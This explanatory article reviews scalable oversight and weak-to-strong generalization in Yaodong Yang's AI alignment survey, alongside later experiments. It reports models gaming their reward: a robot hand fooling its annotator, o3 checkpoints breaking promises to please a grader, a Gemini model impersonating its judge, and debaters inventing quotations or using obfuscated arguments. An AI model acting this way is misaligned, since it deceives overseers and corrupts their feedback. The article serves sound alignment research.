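# Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization in Yaodong Yang's alignment survey

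## The survey and the problem of judging work beyond human ability

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Many of its training methods depend on people judging a system's output, for example by deciding which of two answers is better or whether a summary of a book is faithful to it. Developers then train the system on those judgments. This works as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. When the work is too long or too technical for them, some of their judgments are wrong, and developers train the system on errors that the judges cannot notice. Scalable oversight refers to ways of giving AI systems good feedback on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate unaided.

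Yaodong Yang works on this problem at the Center for AI Safety and Governance, part of Peking University's Institute for AI. He is the corresponding author of *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023), which reviews the whole field.

The group first posted the survey in October 2023 and has revised it several times, most recently in April 2025. Four Peking University researchers, Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu, Boyuan Chen and Borong Zhang, share first authorship. The 2024 text lists 24 authors, some at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Southern California. In October 2025, the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published a shorter version titled *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*. Ji, Qiu, Yang and a fourth author also wrote a Chinese digest, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (2024), for a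 computational linguistics conference.

The survey's first version cannot have covered weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. The topic got its name from an OpenAI paper of December 2023, so the section on it must be a later addition. The 2024 text includes it, but the feedback chapter of the Chinese digest does not.

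### The alignment cycle

Ji and colleagues divide alignment work into two phases. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet a list of alignment requirements, which state the properties they want, the settings in which they want them and how to measure them. Backward alignment consists of assurance and governance. Assurance means finding out how well aligned the system is, through safety evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and interpretability research. Governance means the rules that governments, companies and outside auditors set and enforce. Findings from the backward phase change the requirements for the next round of training, and the cycle repeats. Ji and colleagues want the evaluations in backward alignment to take place before, during and after training, and again once the system is in use.

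The cycle serves four objectives, abbreviated to RICE: robustness (the system works reliably in varied and hostile conditions), interpretability (people can understand its reasoning), controllability (people can direct it and intervene) and ethicality (it respects social norms and values).

Forward alignment has two parts, learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. In learning from feedback, an input and the system's behaviour on it are given, and the problem is how to judge this pair and use the judgment in training. "Behaviour" here includes the system's internal reasoning, so far as anyone can inspect it. In learning under distribution shift, the problem is whether a system aligned on its training inputs stays aligned on different ones. A mathematician who cannot tell whether a proof is sound has a feedback problem. If a system argues honestly throughout training but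 starts to cheat after release, the problem is distribution shift, even if every judgment in training was correct.

An older scheme divides alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the match between what designers want and the goal or reward they specify. Inner alignment is the match between that specification and the goal that the system's behaviour reflects. Ji and colleagues map learning from feedback roughly onto outer alignment and learning under distribution shift roughly onto inner alignment. They prefer their own division because, as critics have pointed out, different people understand the inner/outer terms differently, and because the older split may single out problems that researchers could succeed without solving. Their four parts correspond to what researchers do at particular stages of a system's life, and include assurance and governance, which the older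 scheme leaves out.

### Training on human comparisons

The standard method of learning from feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It rests on the observation that people are better at recognising good behaviour than at demonstrating it or writing a formula for it. It grew out of work by Knox and Stone in 2008. Christiano and colleagues extended it to simulated robots in 2017, and it has since become a common way to fine-tune language models. Ji and colleagues describe it as having three stages.

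Developers first take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good examples of the task, such as following instructions. This produces the starting model, written π<sup>SFT</sup> (for supervised fine-tuning).

Next, the starting model produces two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, to the same prompt *x*, and a human annotator picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model *r*, which assigns every answer a number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between two scores determines the probability of the choice:

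$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores, and predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time when it leads by two points. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the last stage the reward model replaces the annotators. The language model, now written π<sub>φ</sub>, answers prompts, receives a score for each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its parameters φ to maximise

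$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}},\, y \sim \pi_\phi}\left( r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}} \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)$$

The first term is the score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with its strength set by β. It grows as the trained model gives answers that were improbable under the starting model. Developers need this penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, and a language model trained for high scores without constraint will produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. The last term, with weight η, keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.

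How much protection does the penalty give? Leaving out the last term, the objective has a known solution, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to

$$\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward model scores a bad answer one point above a good one and the penalty weight β is 0.5. If training fully optimizes its objective, it multiplies the odds of the bad answer against the good one by *e*², or about seven. A larger β shrinks this factor, but the factor stays above one for any positive β, so the penalty limits the damage from a wrong score without correcting it.

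Comparisons also discard information. Ji and colleagues take an example from Casper and colleagues in which one action always yields a value of 1, while another yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. The second action averages 4 but loses 60% of head-to-head comparisons, so a reward model trained only on which action won will favour the first.

### The convincing false proof

A more serious failure comes from the annotator. Ji and colleagues imagine an AI system that must prove or refute a mathematical hypothesis, and a human evaluator who can be fooled by a sophisticated false proof. The developers want sound proofs, but they can only reward proofs that the evaluator accepts.

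The evaluator's choices fit at least two accounts of what the evaluator wants: sound proofs, or proofs that look sound. As long as the evaluator catches every error, both accounts predict the same choices, so the data cannot separate them. Once the evaluator accepts a false proof, the data include a choice that only the second account explains, and a reward model that fits the data well will learn to score plausibility. The authors call the general problem underspecificity, meaning that more than one human intent fits the same binary feedback.

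A crude version of this problem has already occurred. In an experiment that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017, a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera. The annotator approved because the hand appeared to have grasped the ball.

Language models are trained on human writing, including many statements that people dislike being tricked. Ji and colleagues argue that nothing in the training process makes a reward model built from a language model interpret annotators' choices in light of those statements. Fine-tuning may change whatever part of the network represents human intent, and the language models of the time were poor at applying facts from their training text to a later, unrelated task.

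The remedy they propose is richer feedback than a binary choice. Evaluators could write detailed comments or interact with the system as it works, and in the longer run systems might learn from taking part in social life. A comment that step four does not follow from step three rules out many more hypotheses about the evaluator's wishes than a bare preference for the other proof. The authors then pose three questions by which, they think, one can classify almost any alignment method:

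- Which learning algorithm lets what the system has learned from rich human input guide its reading of later feedback?
- Which prior assumptions lead it to the correct hypothesis about human intent? (The richer the input, the less depends on these.)
- How do developers keep the intent learner itself aligned, given that it too is an AI system and possibly a powerful one?

The proposal deals well with ambiguity, but it helps less when an evaluator has missed an error, since the evaluator will then write a detailed but mistaken comment. In mathematics, a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language. No comparable check exists for legal advice or a research plan, so the evaluator needs help judging the work. Most of the survey's methods of scalable oversight, including debate between AI systems and recursive reward modeling, are meant to provide that help.

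### When the inputs change

Even perfect judgments in training would leave the other half of forward alignment unsolved. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that nobody intended. The standard example is the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin that earns the reward is always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" require the same moves. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran competently past it to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but the training levels gave the agent no reason to learn one goal over the other.

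The experimenters caused the distribution shift in CoinRun by moving the coin, but a system can also change the inputs it will receive, which is called auto-induced distribution shift. For example, a recommender system selects what its users see, which alters their tastes and therefore the system's next data. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system that maximises clicks can raise its score by changing its users' tastes.

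Ji and colleagues partly concede that the boundary between the survey's two halves is less clear than the definitions suggest. Suppose a chatbot trained to be helpful, honest and harmless gives a detailed answer to a dangerous question. This looks like goal misgeneralization if the annotators would have marked such an answer down. But if they had an incentive to reward detail, the fault lies in the feedback, because the chatbot is doing what the feedback taught it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the training instilled. Ji and colleagues think good behaviour in training cannot settle this, because a system that pursues what people want and one that pursues their approval both perform perfectly there.

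### Setting the grader against the user

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) get round this obstacle in an experiment that changes what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* describes the experiment, which was joint work by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

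The researchers invented fictional worlds in which two parties want opposite things, and had a language model write about 4,600 documents on each party's preference, in the form of news articles, internal memos, academic papers and the like. In one world the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. In the mirror world the preferences are the other way round. One copy of the model under study trains on the first set of documents and another copy on the second. Both then do ordinary programming tasks, which do not mention any of this, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions:

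grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops) − (rate when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions)

A gap near zero means the two parties influence the model equally. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the user. The researchers repeated the exercise with quotation marks and error handling. They also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should have little influence, a fictional EU regulation.

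Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test, so the design conveys the preference through documents. The documents also describe a rival because, in earlier trials where they described only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A shift towards the grader's taste could then equally have been an attempt to please the user.

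To test the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to flatter a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The team also measured a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, which was consistent with Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat only weakly.

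The evaluations mainly tested checkpoints, or saved intermediate stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from early to late checkpoints. Results for pairings without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning had thus made the model more responsive to the grader but hardly more so to authority in general.

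The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, gives figures for a choice with more at stake than coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task later turns out to require that tool.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
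| Documents: grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. More strikingly, believing that the grader rewards honesty was enough to lower that rate to 9%, even when the leadership favored the opposite. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

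Most of the measurements come from coding tasks, where reinforcement learning is intense and cues about grading are obvious, and the authors limit their claims to the situations they tested. They cannot rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. The grader in the documents is automated, so the experiment applies to human annotators only by analogy. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages do not describe a finished product.

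Even so, the experiment separates two goals that Ji and colleagues thought indistinguishable in training, by giving the model beliefs under which the goals conflict. It also makes one of their explanations outdated. They thought reward models failed to use what they had read about human wishes because they couldn't apply facts from training documents to later, unrelated tasks. The models in this experiment could do so, and the late checkpoints used that ability largely to satisfy the grader.

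Detecting the tendency is easier than removing it. The usual remedy for goal misgeneralization is to add training situations in which the intended and unintended goals call for different behaviour, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in varied places. Højmark and colleagues doubt this would work on a reward-seeking model. If the model correctly predicts what the grader rewards in the new situations, it will score well there too, so training will not penalise its reward-seeking.

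## Helping people judge: AI feedback, task splitting and debate

A model trained to satisfy a grader also learns the grader's mistakes, so the grader's judgments need to be accurate. Ji and colleagues give two reasons why people working alone cannot supply enough accurate judgments: some work is too hard for them to judge, and human evaluation is expensive and slows training. A cheap AI judge lowers the cost, but it helps with hard tasks only if it judges them better than people do.

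### AI feedback and assisted evaluators

Ji and colleagues group the most direct remedies under the name RLxF, where the *x* stands for some mixture of people and AI. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is at one extreme, with a model doing all the comparing. In the version Bai and colleagues published in 2022, people write a set of principles. The model answers prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, criticises its answers using the principles and rewrites them, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then compares answers for harmlessness, and its choices replace human choices in training the reward model. Lee and colleagues tried both human and AI feedback on summarization in 2023, and human raters found the results about equally good.

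RLAIF works only as long as the model being trained does not learn to exploit the AI judge's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, while a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The researchers had the right answers but kept them out of training. The model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. It had learned to insert passages impersonating the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every answer contained one. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The researchers could detect the decline only by checking against the right answers, which are not available for the tasks on which people most need help.

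At the other end of RLxF, people remain the judges and AI assists them. Wu and colleagues did this for book summaries in 2021 by splitting the task into a tree. The model summarises short passages, then combines those summaries into summaries of longer stretches, up to the whole book. An evaluator at any level only has to read the text one level down. This can fail when a detail seems trivial in chapter two but matters in the last chapter. If the lowest summaries omit it, every check higher up can still pass.

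AI can also help by writing critiques. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they had missed, although the critiques sometimes describe flaws that don't exist. To test whether assistance improves judgment overall, researchers use a design called sandwiching. They choose tasks on which the model outperforms lay participants but experts or an answer key can still determine the right answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided.

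### Iterated distillation and amplification

Ji and colleagues regard RLxF as an elementary form of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), without the iteration. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop between a person, *H*, and an AI agent, *X*:

1. Amplification: *H* receives a question, breaks it into subquestions, puts these to copies of *X* and combines the replies into an answer.
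2. Distillation: developers train *X* to give that answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
3. *H* starts again with the improved *X*.

At first *X* answers at random, so *H* has to work without useful help. Suppose the question is where an item ends up after 64 repetitions of a fixed shuffle, which resembles one of the paper's test tasks. A person who can look up the result of one repetition can work out the result of two by looking twice. Once *X* has learned to answer for two repetitions in one step, asking *X* twice gives the answer for four. Starting from one repetition, six rounds of doubling reach 64.

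The usual analogy for IDA is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. AlphaZero starts with a poor sense of which moves are good, uses that sense to play games against itself (amplification), and trains on those games to pick better moves immediately (distillation). But the rules of Go determine who won, so mistakes in training eventually lead to lost games. IDA has no such outside standard. Christiano and colleagues stress that its goal exists only in how *H* splits questions and combines answers, so nothing outside the loop will correct a drift away from what *H* wants.

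IDA therefore needs errors not to accumulate. Purely as an illustration, suppose that each round preserves alignment with probability 0.99, independently of the other rounds, and that lost alignment never returns. The chance that it survives fifty rounds is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

To raise that chance to 95%, each round would have to succeed with a probability of about 0.999. Nobody knows the real figures, and later rounds might repair some errors or make them worse. Ji and colleagues want distillation to use "narrow" techniques, which train *X* to imitate steps the overseer understands rather than leaving it free to pursue a distant outcome by any means it finds.

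In five toy tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that IDA learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. IDA needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. However, a hand-written algorithm took the place of the human, *H*, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

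### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling (RRM) applies the same idea to evaluation instead of answering. Ji and colleagues take it from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). Developers first train an agent, *A*₀, on unaided human feedback. People then use *A*₀ to help them evaluate the work of a second agent, *A*₁, on a harder task. Once trained, *A*₁ helps them evaluate *A*₂, and so on.

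Ji and colleagues give the example of an AI system that designs a city. Nobody can judge the plan just by looking at it, since many faults would appear only after years of use. So the evaluators train another agent to deal with traffic. Because traffic is also complicated, they train further agents for road width, traffic flow and public transport, until the questions are simple enough for people to judge directly. The survey compares this arrangement to a large corporation, in which the chief executive decides on the advice of department heads, who rely on their own managers.

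The comparison also suggests two ways RRM could go wrong. Departments can each do their job and still produce a bad result together. A road may have the right width and a tram line the right route, yet the two may not fit in the same street. Managers can also learn to tell their superiors what they want to hear, which makes their advice worse, and a reward-seeking helper would have the same tendency. Developers could look for both faults by planting known flaws in some plans and counting how many the assisted evaluators catch.

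RRM needs only human feedback, which is easier to obtain than demonstrations. But it is somewhat less safe, because an agent that maximises a learned reward has more freedom than one that imitates approved steps. Ji and colleagues expect errors to accumulate in RRM much as in IDA.

### Debate

In debate, an opponent looks for faults in an AI system's answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. For example, if Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, even if the judge hadn't thought of passports. Bob can reply that an expedited one takes two weeks.

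Everything depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from the theory of computation. Let *H* be a judge that can only do quick checks. Alice wins a debate about the question *q* if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever reply *x*₁ Bob gives, she has a further answer, and so on, until the judge agrees with her. With enough rounds and perfect play, such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

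For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, which is far too many for any judge to count. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names that half, and Alice splits it again. After 100 halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

The argument assumes that Bob knows which half is false. In experiments with human debaters, described in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that he often would not. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, picks some number *X*, and claims that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a standard test that the number has factors, so at least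 one of the claims must be false, but reliably identifying which one would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof must also contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge has no good way to tell which debater is right. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and could construct them for all the physics questions they were studying.

Ji and colleagues describe cross-examination as a reply to dishonest debaters. It lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. Suppose someone claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10: three from 0 to 5 and two from 5 to 10. Each half is defensible alone, but together they count 5 twice. The saved copy does not know which half the debate later turned to, so it must either commit to a meaning of "from 5" or contradict the debater it was copied from. Cross-examination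 deals with this kind of ambiguity but does little about obfuscation, where the dishonest debater is perfectly consistent and neither side knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano say that they have no fix for obfuscation and think it may limit IDA as well.

The best theoretical answer so far, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes Bob's task. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob only has to assign each a probability. Alice must then pick one of his numbers and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither player can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA case, Bob could give both claims low probabilities without knowing where the factors are, and Alice, who does not know either, could not show that he was wrong.

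Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can on average beat a dishonest Alice using not much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions that are supported only by unstable arguments. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original version's main theorem, which came from how that version defined stability.

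### Removing the incentive to mislead

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a person and an AI system share a reward that depends on a parameter θ. The person knows θ, while the AI system starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and has to learn more from what the person does and says. CIRL gives the human judge no extra help, but Ji and colleagues count it as scalable oversight because it addresses the system's incentive to fool the judge. An AI system that maximises a fixed score gains by fooling whoever awards it. In CIRL, the score is whatever the person actually wants, so fooling the person only makes the system's best source of information about the score less reliable.

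This holds only if the AI system has a good model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. Suppose the system starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the evaluator who accepts a false proof wants sound proofs rather than plausible ones, and that someone who wants plausible proofs would always accept this one. If the system's model gives a person who wants sound proofs a one in ten chance of being fooled, a single acceptance cuts the odds to about 10 to 1. If the model gives them no chance of being fooled, the odds drop to zero. Even with the one in ten chance, three such mistakes, treated as independent, would leave odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong conclusion. CIRL changes the AI system's objective, but the system still has to interpret mistaken feedback.

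| Method | What it assumes | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | Training will not find the AI judge's errors | Reward rises while accuracy on questions with known answers falls |
| People assisted by AI | Critiques identify real flaws, and splitting loses nothing important | Assisted judges agree with experts no more often than unaided ones |
| IDA | People can split the task, and errors do not accumulate | Accuracy falls as questions need more levels of splitting |
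| RRM | Good checks on the parts add up to a good judgment of the whole | Evaluators miss planted flaws, especially conflicts between parts |
| Debate | Truth is easier to argue for than falsehood | Judges choose more false answers as debaters become more persuasive |
| CIRL | The AI system models human behaviour and mistakes correctly | The system stops asking and deferring while people still object |

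### Is evaluating easier than doing?

Ji and colleagues find that IDA, RRM and debate share the premise that evaluating work can be easier than producing it. This is true of many problems, such as sudoku, where almost anyone can check a completed grid. It is less clear for the mathematics in the Google DeepMind experiment. A faulty derivation can end in the right number, so a judge who spots a fault may still have to solve the problem to rule on the final answer.

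Most experiments on the premise use debate. The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a language model argued for three rounds over a question about a science-fiction story that they could read but the judge could not. A tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions.

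| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, as expected if truth has the advantage in a debate. But the judges' only disadvantage was not having the text, and a debater could often win by quoting the decisive sentence.

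Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to testing the premise. A strong model answers a programming or logic problem, a second copy agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. Compared with letting the first model argue its case unopposed, adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped in the pairings where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. How much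 better the strong model was at checking answers than at producing them did not predict which pairings would benefit. The judge also had to check the critic's claims, and in the two unsuccessful pairings it tended to summarise them instead. Five pairings are few, and neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful ones, so the experiment cannot separate the conditions' effects. Still, it suggests that the survey makes the wrong comparison in asking whether evaluating is easier than doing, because a weak judge benefits only from a helper that evaluates better than the judge and whose claims the judge can check.

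Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave almost all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The long exchanges in the original proposal were therefore unnecessary in their experiment.

Results with human judges are less encouraging than Khan's. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. The improvement is real, but guessing between two answers would give 50%. The paper also reports a benefit on related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. A weighted combination of several people's votes reached 65.3%. When similar judges discussed a case among themselves,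 however, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong one. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debaters trained to win will use whatever works on the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect, but training also selects for what succeeds in much the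 same way. The study did not test debates in which both sides used such tricks.

Truth may have the smallest persuasive advantage among the people who most need help judging claims. In conversations reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a single language model tried to persuade people of true or false claims. Falsehoods were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, but truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people with little confidence. People evaluating work beyond their ability will usually be in the less confident group. An opponent arguing the other side might restore truth's advantage, but these conversations didn't include one.

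These experiments measure how well people or models judge debates, but the survey relies on debate as a source of training signals. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues also tested this use by adding a critic to the mathematics training and splitting the reward between solver and critic. For example, if six of eight samples of the judge's verdict favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver no longer learned to impersonate the judge. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training, but this mattered much less with the critic because accuracy stayed near its peak.

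The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In earlier trials without this limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured them. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. A rebuttal by the solver recovered most of the lost accuracy, so further rounds may be more useful with training than Elasky and colleagues found them to be without it.

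In a separate trial, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its only task. When they rewarded it instead for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's decisions changed too rarely or too unpredictably for the critic to learn from them.

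## Training strong models on weaker supervision

Task splitting, AI critiques and debate all try to improve the judgments developers use to train a system. The survey notes that these methods may fail when evaluating a piece of work is no easier than producing it, because smaller tasks and AI help then yield no reliable signal. For such cases it discusses weak-to-strong generalization, in which developers train the system on the flawed judgments they have and hope it will perform better than its supervisor.

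A model trained on wrong labels could learn to repeat the mistakes, but it may do better by drawing on what it learned earlier. A language model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate which task the model should do, and mostly correct labels may be enough for that.

### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They wanted to learn about superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Since no such systems existed, a small model took the place of the human supervisor and a large model took the place of the superhuman system. The procedure has three steps:

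1. Train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train the large model (the student) on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

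$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margins varied widely.

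| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Intermediate models |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

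The confidence bonus is an extra training term that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, results improved when the small model trained a slightly larger one, which then trained the next. Training through intermediate models did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modeling.

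The poor result on reward modeling matters most for alignment, because RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF with ordinary human supervision will probably work badly for superhuman models unless researchers find new methods.

### When students copy mistakes

Students that train for too long start to learn the supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also supports not training too long, and finds that the supervisor has to be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

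A student model's accuracy depends on the kind of errors in its training labels as well as the number. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with the same accuracy. When the errors were random, the student had no pattern to copy and became much more accurate than its labels. It improved little when the errors came from a supervisor whose reasoning it could reproduce exactly.

A further experiment made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence bonus. This matters for human supervision because models trained on human writing are likely to be very good at predicting what a person would say. In the main experiments, larger students copied their supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, so those results may be too optimistic.

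These results may also be too optimistic because the students had probably been trained on human discussions of many of the test tasks, whereas nobody will have written down the answers to superhuman ones. As a partial check, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise vision models that had been trained without classification labels. The PGR was still around 50%.

### Combining generalization with oversight

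*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* cautions that weak-to-strong generalization is hard to confirm when people do not know the right answer. PGR cannot help in such cases because calculating it requires a model trained on correct labels.

They therefore look for ways to combine the method with scalable oversight. One of their examples is the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which weaker judges became more accurate by reading debates between stronger models. Such debates might produce better labels, but Khan and colleagues did not train a strong model on the judges' verdicts.

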